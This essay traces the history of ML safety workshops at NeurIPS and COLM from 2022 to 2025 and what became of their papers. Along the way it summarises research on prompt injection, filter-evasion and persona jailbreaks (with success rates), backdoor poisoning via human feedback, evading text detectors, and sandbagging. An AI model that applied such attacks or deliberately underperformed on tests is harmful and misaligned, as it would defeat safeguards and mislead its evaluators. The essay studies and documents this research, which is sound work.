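Rando and colleagues therefore argued that developers should make the safety measures in future models fully open and document them properly, so that outsiders could help improve them. Some filters may be easier to evade once published, but secrecy had achieved very little here. Five researchers had worked out the rules soon after the release, and determined attackers could have done the same. Secrecy mostly kept the rules from developers who wanted to use the filter responsibly.

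### Why the two papers suited a workshop

Timing was the most obvious reason. The deadline for the 2022 NeurIPS main track was in May, three months before Stable Diffusion's public release, so a paper about its filter could not have appeared there that year. The workshop deadline came less than six weeks after the release, and the authors presented their findings in December, while developers were still deciding how to use the program.

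Both papers were also narrow enough to fit in a few pages, since each covered the weaknesses of one system at one moment. A main-track reviewer might reasonably ask whether the same attacks would work on other models or on the system's next version, and answering properly could take months of extra experiments. By then the companies might have replaced both systems. Workshop readers could use the findings immediately, even though nobody yet knew how general they were.

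The authors' employer also mattered, at least for Perez and Ribeiro, who worked at AE Studio. The company sells software development and data science, and its essay about the paper ends with an invitation to prospective clients. Because a consultancy has no thesis committee to satisfy, it gains more from being early on a subject that customers have begun to worry about, and from having an award to show them.

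AE Studio made good use of the award. Its account opens by saying that it won "a fancy award at a highfalutin’ ML conference (NeurIPS 2022)" and mentions the workshop only a few paragraphs later. Machine learning researchers would want to know immediately whether the award came from a workshop or the main track. Most clients probably wouldn't, so a workshop award could impress them as much as a main-track one. Oxford's computer science department also announced the prize, but was more careful and put the word "workshop" in its headline.

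Rando and colleagues also ended by recommending how companies should release models. Main-track papers can include advice like this, but reviewers mainly judge the technical contribution. The workshop listed the handling of machine learning systems as one of its four topics, so the recommendation was within its scope.

### Paying authors to write about existential risk

The organisers' most unusual decision was to set aside $50,000 for researchers who adequately explained how their work related to existential risk from AI. Authors also had to engage with existing arguments for such risks or with strategies to reduce them, so a closing sentence about the importance of safety would not be enough.

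Suppose a researcher has a new method for finding hidden triggers in a neural network. In a main-track paper, the researcher would show that it finds more triggers than earlier methods, with fewer false alarms. To compete for the prize, the researcher would also need to explain why this matters for human survival. They could argue that a very capable system might behave well during tests and then act differently once it had a chance to cause harm, and that a tool for finding hidden triggers might expose this in advance. They would then have to consider whether triggers that people plant are a good model for behaviour that a system develops by itself.

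Main-track reviewers have little reason to reward those paragraphs. They assess whether experiments or proofs support a paper's claims, and no experiment in the paper could settle whether an AI system will one day endanger humanity. A sceptical reviewer might even count the discussion against the paper as speculation, and it takes up space that could be used for another experiment. NeurIPS did ask main-track authors whether they had discussed possible negative effects of their work, but the workshop organisers wanted to hear about harm the work might prevent.

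Besides encouraging authors, the prize was one way to act on the warning at SafeML about confusing near-term problems with long-term ones. An author who has to explain how a present-day experiment connects to a future catastrophe may notice that the connection is weak. Readers can criticise the argument more easily when authors state their motives. The prize also gave researchers new to the subject a reason to read the existing arguments.

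The organisers were paying for an explanation of the work, which authors could write after they had finished their experiments. A team with an ordinary robustness paper could add a persuasive page about extinction without changing the research. People who already knew the arguments had an advantage, whatever the quality of their work. The organisers limited this problem by keeping the two halves of the prize money separate, so nobody had to write about existential risk to win a best-paper award. The prize was probably better at starting conversations than at changing what people worked on, since the newsletter advertised it only weeks or months before the deadline.

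### The trustworthy machine learning workshop

On the same Friday, NeurIPS hosted a related workshop, Trustworthy and Socially Responsible Machine Learning (TSRML). Its organisers were Huan Zhang, Linyi Li, Chaowei Xiao, Zico Kolter, Anima Anandkumar and Bo Li, none of whom organised the ML Safety Workshop. In NeurIPS's *Trustworthy and Socially Responsible Machine Learning*, they describe it as a "first attempt" to bring together researchers in security, privacy, fairness, ethics, game theory and machine learning. The ML Safety Workshop was also presented as a first.

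The TSRML organisers started from harms caused by systems in use at the time. TSRML (2022) refers to the use of machine learning in healthcare, education and law, and to evidence that models can discriminate against already disadvantaged groups. The ML Safety organisers also cared about current systems, but they wanted authors to think about much more capable ones as well.

The difference was smaller in the research itself. TSRML's *Schedule* (2022) lists six contributed talks, four of them about robustness: in models that work on networks of connected data, in groups of learning agents, in image classification with the help of diffusion models, and in systems that many parties train together. The other two were about adapting large models without exposing private data and a system that lets people ask in ordinary language why a model made a prediction. Five of the six would have fit the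 ML Safety workshop's categories. The privacy talk had no obvious place there, and none of the six was about alignment.

The two workshops also shared some speakers. The ML Safety panel, recorded on SlidesLive, included Bo Li, who co-organised TSRML, and Dorsa Sadigh, who gave an invited talk at TSRML and sat on its panel. The workshops ran at the same time for most of the day, so anyone interested in both had to switch between them, which was easier because they were online.

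TSRML's *Call for Papers* (2022) allowed dual submission with other workshops and conferences, as well as papers that overlapped with their authors' recent publications. It did not allow papers already presented at the main NeurIPS conference or at other machine learning conferences. Accepted papers were posted on the workshop's website but were non-archival. The call recommended a maximum of six pages, which was not enforced, and review was double-blind.

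These rules made TSRML useful to authors at several stages. The submission deadline was 5 October, extended by two days. ICLR's deadline had passed a week earlier, so a team could send its full paper to ICLR and a six-page version to TSRML. A team that NeurIPS had rejected in September could also submit. The organisers planned to send decisions by 23 October, 18 days after the deadline. That is quick for double-blind review, but it leaves reviewers little time to check a proof or rerun an experiment.

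Researchers with a paper on robustness therefore had at least two suitable workshops that day, and some had more. The robot learning workshop's theme was trustworthy robotics, and it invited work on robustness and safety evaluation. Another workshop covered deploying and monitoring machine learning systems, mainly from the point of view of people who keep commercial services running. Main tracks were also already publishing plenty of research on adversarial robustness. Researchers who wanted to write about debate, modal tasks or the risk of extinction had fewer options, and of these workshops, the ML Safety Workshop asked for such work most directly.

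## 2023 and 2024: where the 2022 workshop papers went next

The ML Safety Workshop accepted more than a hundred papers, and nobody seems to have published a tally of what became of them. Only two of the ten award winners are easy to identify, the ones AE Studio and Oxford announced, so the winners cannot serve as a sample. This section relies instead on individual papers. Most come from *ML Safety at NeurIPS and Paradigmatic AI Safety*, a newsletter issue whose writers picked out fifteen papers on the day of the workshop, and a few come from the workshop's pages on the NeurIPS site.

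These cases can't be used to estimate how often workshop papers were later accepted to a main track. A paper that impresses a newsletter writer is more likely than average to impress a conference reviewer, and a paper that later became well known is easier to trace. Any percentage based on these cases would therefore be too high by an unknown amount. They are still useful for seeing how papers moved on and whether their authors had already planned a main-track version when they submitted to the workshop.

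### Two days between deadlines

Full papers for ICLR 2023 were due on 28 September 2022, two days before the deadline for the ML Safety Workshop. Any workshop paper that appeared in the ICLR main track the following spring was therefore already under review there, at full length, when workshop submissions closed. For these papers, the workshop was not a substitute for a main track.

Some teams may have submitted to a workshop in case ICLR rejected their paper, since ICLR accepted roughly a third of its submissions that year and didn't announce its decisions until January. If ICLR then rejected the paper, the workshop was the only place that had accepted it so far.

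ICLR leaves rejected submissions on OpenReview with the authors' names, so a researcher could search them for the titles and authors listed at the workshop. Papers that NeurIPS rejected in September 2022 are the most likely cases of a workshop standing in for a main track, but they are the hardest to find because NeurIPS keeps rejected papers private unless their authors choose to release them.

### Three workshop papers in the ICLR main track

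At least three papers from the workshop appeared at ICLR 2023. One of them, *Semantic Uncertainty* by Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, starts from a problem in measuring how uncertain a language model is of its answer. A model can phrase the same answer in many ways, so measuring uncertainty by how much the wording varies will make it look uncertain even when its answers all mean the same thing.

Their method has the model answer the same question several times. A smaller model, trained to judge whether one sentence implies another, then compares the answers. Two answers that imply each other go into the same group, and the probability of a meaning is the sum of the probabilities of the sentences in its group. The uncertainty, which they call semantic entropy, is the usual entropy formula applied to meanings instead of sentences:

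H = −Σ p(m) ln p(m), where p(m) is the total probability of meaning m.

Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Australia and answers "Canberra" with probability 0.5, "It's Canberra" with probability 0.3 and "Sydney" with probability 0.2. Treating these as three different answers gives an entropy of 1.03. Grouping the first two gives probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 and an entropy of 0.50, which better describes a model that usually gives the right answer. The method needs no changes to the language model and no labelled examples of right and wrong answers.

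The abstract on the workshop's page begins with the same sentences as the abstract of the ICLR paper. The workshop paper already had the question, the method and the name of the measure, so it was evidently not an early sketch that ICLR reviewers later helped to develop, though abstracts don't show every difference between versions. Kuhn and colleagues didn't post a preprint until February 2023, so the workshop was probably where most readers first saw the work with its authors' names on it.

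In June 2024, after the idea had appeared at ICLR, Farquhar, Kossen, Kuhn and Gal published *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* in *Nature*. They tested newer models and extended the method to longer passages, such as short biographies, by breaking them into separate factual claims. They noted that semantic entropy catches answers a model makes up arbitrarily, because those change from one attempt to the next, but doesn't catch a false answer that the model repeats every time.

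The second paper, "Interpretability in the Wild" by Wang, Variengien and colleagues, examined how GPT-2 small, an early, fairly simple language model, completes sentences like "When Anna and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave a drink to". The model correctly favours "Anna". Wang and colleagues traced this to 26 of its 144 attention heads, the components that move information between words. Some heads detect that "Tom" occurs twice, others suppress the repeated name, and a third group copies the remaining name.

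The researchers proposed three tests of such an explanation. The 26 heads should do the task about as well as the whole model, no other heads should matter, and all 26 should be necessary. The second test was the hardest to satisfy. When the researchers disabled the heads that copy the name, other heads partly took over, so removing components and measuring the damage could have underestimated their importance.

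Jacob Steinhardt co-authored this paper and co-organised the workshop. The NeurIPS rules for 2026, which forbid organisers from submitting to their own workshops, would have excluded it. The paper probably did not need favourable treatment, since ICLR's reviewers accepted it independently, but the workshop and some of its strongest work came from the same small group of people.

"Broken Neural Scaling Laws", by Caballero, Gupta and colleagues, was the third. Researchers often find that a model's error falls smoothly as they increase its size, its training data or the computing power they use. The standard formula is a power law, y = a + b·x^(−c), where x is the scale, y is the error, and a is the error that would remain however large the scale became. Plotted on logarithmic axes, the error above a is a straight line. Caballero and colleagues allowed the line to bend. With one bend, their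 formula is

y = a + b·x^(−c₀)·(1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁·f)

Here d is the scale at which the bend occurs and f sets how gradual it is. The slope is −c₀ well below d, as in an ordinary power law, and −(c₀ + c₁) well above it. If c₀ is 0.1 and c₁ is 0.4, increasing the scale tenfold reduces the removable error by about 21% before the bend and by about 68% after it. Someone who measured only the early part would underestimate how fast the error falls later.

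The formula can have several bends, and it fitted many kinds of task better than earlier formulas did. But more parameters also make a formula easier to fit to past results, so the useful test is whether it predicts results that were not used to fit it. Caballero and colleagues tested this and reported good predictions, but they noted that nobody can extrapolate past a sharp bend without some data from near it. This limit matters a great deal for safety, because people most want to foresee sudden changes.

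All three papers could interest researchers who didn't share the workshop's worries about catastrophe. This may have helped them pass main-track review, but three papers chosen for their success can't show that reviewers rejected the others for being too concerned with long-term risk.

### The Go paper

"Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs", by Wang, Gleave and colleagues, could be a fourth case, but there is no good reason to count it as a workshop paper. It came from safety researchers, was first posted as a preprint in November 2022 and appeared at ICML 2023, but it isn't among the fifteen papers in the newsletter. Those fifteen were selected from more than a hundred, so the omission doesn't prove that the paper was absent from the workshop.

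The Go paper shows how much a few more months could add. The researchers trained a program to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go-playing systems, by finding situations it handled badly. In the first version, the program won mainly by getting KataGo to pass too early, so that KataGo lost under the scoring rules the researchers used. Critics replied that human players would have scored those games differently and that the attack exploited a technicality. The researchers then trained a new attack that beat KataGo by capturing large groups of its stones, and showed that a strong human player could learn the attack and use it without a computer's help. They also changed "professional-level" in the title to "superhuman".

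The ML Safety Workshop came too late to help a paper through review at ICLR 2023, but it was seven weeks before ICML's deadline of 26 January 2023. A workshop team with a similar early result could have run another experiment before submitting to ICML.

### Other conferences and changed titles

Skalse and Abate's workshop paper on goals that no reward can express was called "The Reward Hypothesis is False". In 2023 they published a longer treatment at the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence (UAI), a respected but smaller conference, as "On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards to Express Multi-Objective, Risk-Sensitive, and Modal Tasks". (A Markovian reward depends only on what is happening now, not on the agent's earlier history.)

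The longer UAI version has a plainer title and is more thorough. The workshop paper relied on counterexamples, while the UAI paper gives the exact conditions under which a reward can express a task in each of three classes. These are tasks with several objectives, tasks in which the agent should avoid risk as well as seek a high average result, and the modal tasks from the workshop paper. Most tasks in each class cannot be expressed by any reward. This result shows how common the exceptions are, which reviewers often ask when a paper presents a counterexample.

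Someone searching for the workshop title would miss this paper. Anyone tracing the 2022 papers would therefore have to compare authors and contents as well as titles, and would still have to decide when a paper had changed so much that it was a new one.

Another of the newsletter's fifteen papers distinguished between inputs unlike the training data and inputs that a model can't handle. A model may cope well with an unfamiliar photograph and fail on a familiar one. The description fits "Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need", by Guérin and colleagues, which appeared in AAAI's main conference proceedings in 2023. AAAI had taken submissions in August 2022, well before the workshop deadline. If this is the same work, it too was under review elsewhere when it was submitted to the workshop, and its authors knew that AAAI had accepted it by the time they presented it there.

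### Work that continued without a main-track version

In *Measuring Reliability of Large Language Models through Semantic Consistency* (2022), Raj and two co-authors reworded questions and checked whether a model still gave the same answer. Kuhn and colleagues worked on a closely related problem that autumn, studying a model's different answers to one question. Earlier consistency tests had mostly looked for identical words, which penalises a model for saying the same thing in another way. The new measures compared meanings and agreed better with human judgements of whether two answers were consistent.

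Two teams brought similar ideas to the same workshop, and one of them had a full paper at ICLR within five months. The other team took longer. In August 2023 its three researchers and a new colleague posted a follow-up preprint, *Semantic Consistency for Assuring Reliability of Large Language Models* (Raj, Gupta and colleagues, 2023). It kept the measures and added a way to improve a model's consistency by having it produce several candidate answers and then choose among them. They revised the preprint again in April 2025, more than two years after the workshop. Jagielski's point about slow full versions applies here, so a tally of the 2022 papers would need to include its date.

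The paper on two-turn debate seems to have stayed a workshop paper. Parrish and colleagues had already found, in work presented at another workshop earlier in 2022, that one round of arguments didn't help people answer difficult questions about a text. For the ML Safety Workshop, they added a round of counter-arguments and got the same result.

The question of whether debate helps people answer questions correctly reached a main track through a different paper. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, by Khan and colleagues, won a best-paper award at ICML 2024. Samuel Bowman and Ethan Perez worked on both this paper and the earlier ones. This time, language models wrote the arguments, and the judges could not read the text the questions were about. Human judges were 88% accurate with debate and 60% accurate without any help.

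Khan's paper has different debaters, a different set-up and a different conclusion from Parrish's, so it isn't an extended version of the workshop paper and shouldn't be counted as a success for it. But the two belong to one line of research, whose negative results appeared at workshops and whose positive result appeared in a main track. A reader who kept up only with main-track papers would have had a more favorable view of debate than someone who had followed the subject from the beginning. The later result doesn't overturn the earlier ones, because debate may help only when the judges can't check the text themselves.

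Some workshop papers are harder to place. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Duan and colleagues studied reward functions learned from people's preferences. Researchers usually train the reward function and the agent together, and if the agent behaves well, they conclude that the reward function is good. McKinney and colleagues instead used the finished reward function to train a new agent from scratch, which sometimes failed. The reward function had been adequate for the situations the first agent encountered, but the new agent began by behaving almost at random and so encountered different ones.

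This warning was useful to anyone who planned to learn a reward once and reuse it, and a five-page paper was enough to convey it. It is unclear whether that paper, or the Oxford paper on side effects that won one of the workshop's prizes, led to a main-track paper. Anyone tracing the workshop papers would have to list both outcomes as unknown rather than workshop-only, since a later version could exist without being well known.

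### The GPT-3 and Stable Diffusion papers

Neither of the two papers that drew the most attention at the workshop appears to have been published at another venue later. ML Anthology, an online catalogue of machine learning papers, lists Perez and Ribeiro's "Ignore Previous Prompt" as a NeurIPS 2022 workshop paper, and other researchers cite it that way.

By the end of 2024, hundreds of papers had cited *Ignore Previous Prompt*, a 2022 workshop paper from a consultancy about getting language models to disregard their instructions. One of the best known is *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (2023) by Schulhoff and colleagues. They ran a public competition in which people tried to do the same thing, and collected more than 600,000 attempts. Their paper appeared in the main proceedings of EMNLP, a leading conference on language processing. The workshop paper had helped to define a problem that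 main-track reviewers now accepted as worth studying.

In Perez and Ribeiro's attacks, a malicious user types the instruction. Greshake and colleagues showed in 2023 that an attacker could instead hide instructions in a web page or an email for someone else's AI assistant to read. The victim is then an innocent user who may never see the text. They published this at AISec, the security workshop that Jagielski gave as an example of a good final venue. Two early landmarks in the study of these attacks were therefore workshop papers, although AISec publishes proceedings and the ML Safety Workshop didn't.

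Rando and colleagues put their paper on the Stable Diffusion filter online on 3 October 2022, three days after the workshop deadline. They revised it four times, most recently on 10 November, a month before the workshop met. They have not expanded the preprint into a longer paper since presenting it there.

Later research went beyond the one filter that the workshop paper examined. For example, Yang and colleagues built SneakyPrompt, which automatically searches for wording that gets past image generators' filters. They tested it on several filters, including those of a commercial product, and discussed the workshop paper as related work. They published it in 2024 at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, which is as competitive as the main machine learning conferences.

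Javier Rando and Florian Tramèr, who co-wrote the workshop paper, were capable of getting into a main track. They had a paper at ICLR 2024 on how an attacker could plant a hidden trigger in a language model by corrupting the human feedback used to train it. They probably decided that a new project was a better use of a year than a longer paper about an old filter. A workshop-only paper can look like a failure in a table of outcomes even when its authors just preferred to work on something else.

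Citations show that other researchers found these papers useful, but not that they did so because of the workshop. Both papers would probably have found many readers without one, because they were online as preprints and concerned products that millions of people had heard of, and PromptInject came with code that anyone could run.

### A baseline from 2014

The best available figures on how often a rejected paper is later published elsewhere come from Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, who chaired the programme of NeurIPS 2014 and ran the two-committee experiment that Hendrycks and Woodside later cited. In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021), they traced what happened to the papers that the conference had rejected.

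Cortes and Lawrence traced 680 of the 1,264 papers rejected from NeurIPS 2014 and found that 427 had appeared at other venues. The remaining 253 were online only as preprints or on other websites. AAAI had published more of the rejected papers than any other venue, and some had appeared at ICML or at a later NeurIPS.

The 427 papers are 63% of those that Cortes and Lawrence traced, but only 34% of all the rejected papers. The true share of rejected papers that were later published is higher than 34%, because some of the 584 missing papers must have been published under titles that the search didn't recognise. It would be 80% if all of them had been published, but it is probably closer to 34%, since a published paper is easier to find than an abandoned one.

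A rate of later publication for the ML Safety Workshop would be hard to compare with these figures because the two groups of papers started from different positions. Every paper in the 2014 group was a full-length submission that a main track had just rejected. Many workshop papers were only a few pages long, and some of their authors had no plans for a longer version. Others, like the three ICLR papers, were already under review at a main track and had not been rejected anywhere. The short papers would probably lower the workshop's rate, and the papers under review would probably raise it.

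Cortes and Lawrence also allowed more time. They looked about seven years after the conference, long enough for a paper to be rejected several times and still get published, whereas the workshop papers had had two years by the end of 2024. The "other venues" in the 2014 study included journals and smaller conferences as well as NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, so Skalse and Abate's UAI paper would count as a success there but not in a tally of those three conferences alone.

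The fairest comparison would use only the workshop papers that NeurIPS had rejected in September 2022. They had the same kind of history as the 2014 papers, so the comparison could test whether a few weeks' delay and a poster at a safety workshop affected their chances. But only their authors and NeurIPS know which papers those are.

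## 2023 to 2025: workshops on responsible and trustworthy language models

OpenAI released ChatGPT nine days before the ML Safety Workshop met. A year later, much of the field was studying language models, and several new workshops focused almost entirely on them. One of these, Socially Responsible Language Modelling Research (SoLaR), met at NeurIPS in 2023 and 2024. In 2025 it moved to the Conference on Language Modeling (COLM), a new conference devoted to language models.

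SoLaR's organisers wanted to bring together researchers in AI ethics and AI safety. Ethics researchers mostly study harms that systems already cause, such as discrimination against women or ethnic minorities. Safety researchers worry more about criminals misusing powerful systems, or about everyone losing control of them. In 2023 the two groups often argued in public about which problems deserved more attention.

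### Three years of SoLaR

The first workshop took place at NeurIPS in New Orleans on 16 December 2023. Its twelve organisers included David Krueger, who had presented a paper at SafeML in 2019, Samuel Bowman, who had worked on the debate experiments, and Su Lin Blodgett, known for her research on bias in language technology. Their description in the conference programme, *Socially Responsible Language Modelling Research (SoLaR)* (2023), lists fairness, equity, accountability, transparency and safety as shared commitments. They also invited papers from philosophy, law and policy.

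The speakers came from both groups. Deborah Raji talked about assessing real-world harms, Diyi Yang about culture, and Yejin Choi about privacy and moral disagreement. Andy Zou covered universal jailbreaks, text that bypasses the safety training of many different models. Owain Evans, who had spoken at the 2017 alignment workshop, asked whether models can reason without writing out their steps. The economist Anton Korinek, who belongs to neither group, discussed economic disruption.

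The organisers accepted 60 papers and picked 16 of them as spotlights. The programme lists only accepted papers, so it doesn't show what share of submissions the organisers accepted.

The second workshop, in Vancouver on 14 December 2024, had 71 papers and 6 spotlights. Half of the organisers returned, and Choi joined them. They now stated their purpose more directly. According to NeurIPS's *Socially Responsible Language Modelling Research (SoLaR)* (2024), they wanted to promote dialogue between AI safety researchers and the "FATE" (fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics) community, and between technical and policy researchers. The speakers were Been Kim, Zico Kolter, Rida Qadri, Peter Henderson and Hannah Rose Kirk. Kolter had co-organised the 2022 workshop on trustworthy machine learning.

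The organizers also held a panel on whether it is socially responsible to keep trying to build more general and capable models, as several leading companies were openly doing. A workshop is a good place for that question because no experiment can answer it and some of the audience presumably worked for those companies.

The third workshop met in Montreal on 10 October 2025. SoLaR (2025) lists three invited speakers: Yulia Tsvetkov, David Duvenaud and Golnoosh Farnadi. Tsvetkov spoke about the safety and ethics of AI agents in health care. Duvenaud, in a talk titled "Alignment is Not Enough", discussed how institutions and states might seek power after AI becomes as capable as people. Both subjects are hard to classify as only ethics or only safety.

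### Ethics and safety papers side by side

The 2023 programme includes abstracts, so the 60 papers can be sorted roughly by subject, though many could fit more than one.

| Subject | Papers in 2023 |
|---|---|
| Bias, and how data represent people | 12 |
| Aligning models with people's preferences | 9 |
| Interpretability | 9 |
| Jailbreaks, and detecting machine-written text | 6 |
| Privacy | 4 |
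| Policy | 4 |
| Evaluation, reliability and other subjects | 16 |

SoLaR mixed safety and fairness research much more evenly than earlier safety workshops had. Two of SafeML's 35 papers were on fairness, and none of the 17 papers sampled from the ML Safety Workshop was about bias. Alongside work on jailbreaks, SoLaR had posters on stereotypes in Korean online comments and on how ChatGPT describes different ethnic groups. The organisers also balanced the talks. Besides the best paper, which was on jailbreaks, they chose two papers for short presentations, one about aligning an assistant with a group's unspoken norms and the other about detecting subtle misogyny in film subtitles.

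Papers that combine the two subjects are better evidence than posters displayed in the same room, because researchers can present side by side and still have little to say to each other. There were perhaps five such papers in 2023, and the best were very good.

The best-paper award went to "Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4", by Zheng-Xin Yong, Cristina Menghini and Stephen Bach. They translated harmful English requests into languages for which developers have little training data, and sent the translations to GPT-4. In 79% of cases, the model gave an answer that could help with the harmful goal. Attacks in more widely used languages succeeded much less often. Ethics researchers had long complained that developers neglect speakers of smaller languages. Yong and colleagues pointed out that this neglect now endangered everyone, since anyone can use a free translation service. The paper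 doesn't seem to have had a main-track version.

Anand Siththaranjan, Cassidy Laidlaw and Dylan Hadfield-Menell studied what happens when the people who train a model disagree. Developers commonly show people pairs of answers, ask which is better, and train the model on their choices. Suppose 60 of 100 people slightly prefer answer A, while the other 40 strongly prefer B because A would hurt them. If a slight preference is worth 1 point and a strong one 10, B wins 400 points to 60. But the training data include only which answer each person preferred, so A wins 60 to 40.

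Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that standard training combines people's choices using a voting rule called the Borda count, which ranks an option by how often people prefer it to the alternatives. This creates an ethics problem, because minorities with a lot at stake can lose, and a safety problem, because people have a reason to misreport their preferences to influence the model. The researchers proposed learning a range of possible scores for each answer instead of one, so that developers can see where people disagree. Chatbots trained using these ranges were harder to jailbreak.

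Swanand Kadhe and colleagues showed that a method for making unwanted data easier to remove from a language model can also make the system less fair. The method combines several smaller models trained on separate parts of the data, so that only the one trained on the unwanted data has to be retrained. Kadhe and colleagues suggested a correction to apply afterwards. Researchers who worked only on data removal, or only on fairness, could easily have missed the problem.

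Of the remaining two, "Prompt Risk Control" presents a method that can limit both very bad answers and unequal treatment of users. The other, by Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues, criticizes how loosely researchers use the word "alignment". Five papers out of 60 is not many, but researchers had little time to respond to a new workshop, and most had presumably done the work before they heard of it.

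By 2024 the balance had moved somewhat towards safety. In 2023 ten papers measured or tried to reduce bias, stereotypes or hateful language. Judging by their titles, eight did in 2024, although the programme was larger. Papers about models that deceive people, hide their abilities, resist training or improve other AI systems rose from about two to about nine. Three of these were about sandbagging, where a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. Teun van der Weij and Felix Hofstätter co-wrote all three, so one small group accounts for a good part of the increase.

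These counts don't show what the organisers wanted, because the organisers could choose only from the papers submitted. Ethics researchers had other places to publish, including two established conferences with proceedings. Safety researchers working on sandbagging had fewer obvious alternatives, and the organisers of a workshop with "socially responsible" in its name were willing to accept their papers.

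Organisers co-wrote some of the papers. Alan Chan co-wrote three in 2023, including a spotlight paper with Krueger on the dangers of making downloadable models easier to modify. Four of the 2024 organisers co-wrote a paper on moderating harmful requests. The NeurIPS rules for 2026 would have excluded all of these papers.

### What SoLaR let authors submit

In the 2025 call for papers, the organisers invited scientific papers, position papers, policy papers and work in progress, up to five pages each. At least two reviewers read each paper without knowing who wrote it, and authors received the reviews. The organisers put accepted papers on the workshop's website but published no proceedings, so every paper was non-archival. They encouraged authors to add a statement about their work's possible effects on society.

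The organisers divided submissions into two tracks with separate reviewers. The technical track was for experiments, algorithms and mathematics, and the sociotechnical track was for qualitative studies, policy proposals and conceptual work. Authors could send position papers to either track. As a rough guide, the organisers said that the sociotechnical track would suit papers suitable for two ethics conferences, the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT) or the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES).

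The workshop divided submissions between technical and sociotechnical reviewers by method rather than subject. Tests for gender bias and deception would both go to the technical reviewers, while a legal analysis of either would go to the sociotechnical ones. This was sensible for a workshop that wanted to mix ethics and safety. It also kept technical reviewers from marking down legal arguments for lacking experimental results.

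SoLaR had an unusual rule on earlier publication. It barred scientific papers that had already appeared at an archival venue, but allowed non-scientific papers that had appeared at one outside the main machine learning venues. A philosopher could therefore publish an article in a journal and then submit it to SoLaR to reach machine learning researchers, in which case the workshop was not a substitute for publication.

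The 2024 call had nearly the same rules, so the organisers brought most of them from NeurIPS to COLM.

The policy papers were the least suited to main tracks. In 2023, for example, Carson Ezell and Abraham Loeb argued that the United States might need a new agency to watch for harms from general-purpose models after their release. Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues proposed an international consortium to evaluate the risks of advanced systems. Neither paper offered the new method or result that a typical main-track reviewer would look for. The same was true of "An Archival Perspective on Pretraining Data", which the organisers selected as a spotlight. In it, Meera Desai, Abigail Jacobs and Dallas Card compared the text used to train language models to a historical archive, whose keepers decide what is worth preserving.

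Position papers were in a similar situation until the conferences began to issue separate calls for them. Work in progress still had to wait. Hugo Fry and colleagues, for instance, tried to improve a method that uses a model's internal activity to find out whether the model represents a statement as true. They found that one change "tentatively" improved accuracy on a test. Other people working on the method would want to know that, but it isn't enough for a main-track paper.

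Only about nine of the 60 SoLaR papers in 2023 were arguments, proposals or conceptual frameworks with no experiments or proofs. Judging by the titles, the number was similar in 2024. Most SoLaR papers were therefore technical work of a kind that main tracks already published, though individual papers may have been too short or too early. The workshop most clearly filled a gap for the nontechnical papers, about one in seven, and policy papers could also have been submitted to FAccT or AIES.

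The dates also made SoLaR useful as a fallback. According to ServiceNow's *Conference on Language Modeling (COLM), 2025* (2025), COLM's main-track papers were due on 27 March 2025. Authors received reviews on 27 May and decisions on 7 July. SoLaR accepted submissions from 5 June to 27 June, including papers still under review at COLM or NeurIPS. Authors who expected rejection after bad COLM reviews had a month to prepare and submit five pages to SoLaR, which replied on 24 July.

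### Where five of the 2023 papers went

Like the 2022 papers, the five below are not a random sample, but they show how different the paths could be.

*Prompt Risk Control* (Zollo, Morrill and colleagues, 2024) addresses a problem with how developers choose prompts, the instructions they write for a language model. Developers usually try several prompts on some test questions and keep the one with the best average result. But that prompt can still produce a few terrible answers, or it may have done well on the test by luck.

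The method instead calculates an upper limit on how badly each prompt is likely to do. The simplest version uses a standard result in statistics, Hoeffding's inequality. If each answer gets a loss between 0 (perfect) and 1 (useless), a developer who tries k prompts on n questions can be confident, except with probability δ, that for every prompt

true average loss ≤ observed average loss + √(ln(k/δ) / 2n)

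With 20 prompts, 500 questions and a 5% chance of error, the last term is about 0.08. A prompt with an observed loss of 0.10 might therefore have a true loss of up to 0.18, and a developer who can't accept more than 0.15 should reject it or test it further. Zollo and colleagues compared several ways of calculating such limits. They also covered the worst answers, differences in quality between groups of users, and cases where real users' questions differ from those in the test. They tried the method on chatbots, code generation and summaries of medical questions.

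In a note on the preprint, Zollo lists both the SoLaR acceptance and publication at ICLR 2024. ICLR submissions were due on 28 September 2023 and decisions came in January, so this paper, like the three ICLR papers from the ML Safety Workshop, was already under review when its authors presented the poster.

The same is true of *Language Model Detectors Are Easily Optimized Against* (Nicks, Mitchell and colleagues, 2024), a paper on programs that try to recognise machine-written text. Teachers use these programs to catch students who hand in a chatbot's essays. Nicks, Mitchell and colleagues trained a language model to evade them. They used the detector's score as a reward, so the model learned to write text that the detector rated as human, and they added a penalty to stop its writing from changing too much.

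Nicks and colleagues measured the results by AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a random piece of machine-written text a higher score for being machine-written than a random piece of human writing. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Training the language model for less than a day reduced one OpenAI detector's AUROC from 0.84 to 0.62, with little loss of fluency. When the researchers allowed the writing to change more, the AUROC fell to 0.30, so the detector usually gave the human writing the higher score. The trained model also evaded detectors that were not used in its training. The researchers advised people to stop relying on these detectors.

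The Nicks paper had the same title and central results at SoLaR as at ICLR, so the workshop was again a preview. ICLR's reviewers accepted both papers, though SoLaR's organisers had made neither a spotlight. The workshop's best paper seems not to have been published beyond the workshop. The two sets of reviewers may have wanted different things, but with so few papers the difference could also be chance.

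*Scalable and Transferable Black-Box Jailbreaks for Language Models via Persona Modulation* (Shah, Feuillade–Montixi and colleagues, 2023) describes how to get models to break their rules by giving them a character to play. A model that refuses to explain how to launder money may agree when playing someone who would happily do so. Writing a suitable character for every harmful request takes time, so the researchers had a language model do it. GPT-4 gave harmful answers 42.5% of the time with the characters and 0.23% without them. The same prompts worked on Claude 2 in 61.0% of cases and on Vicuna, an open model, in 35.9%.

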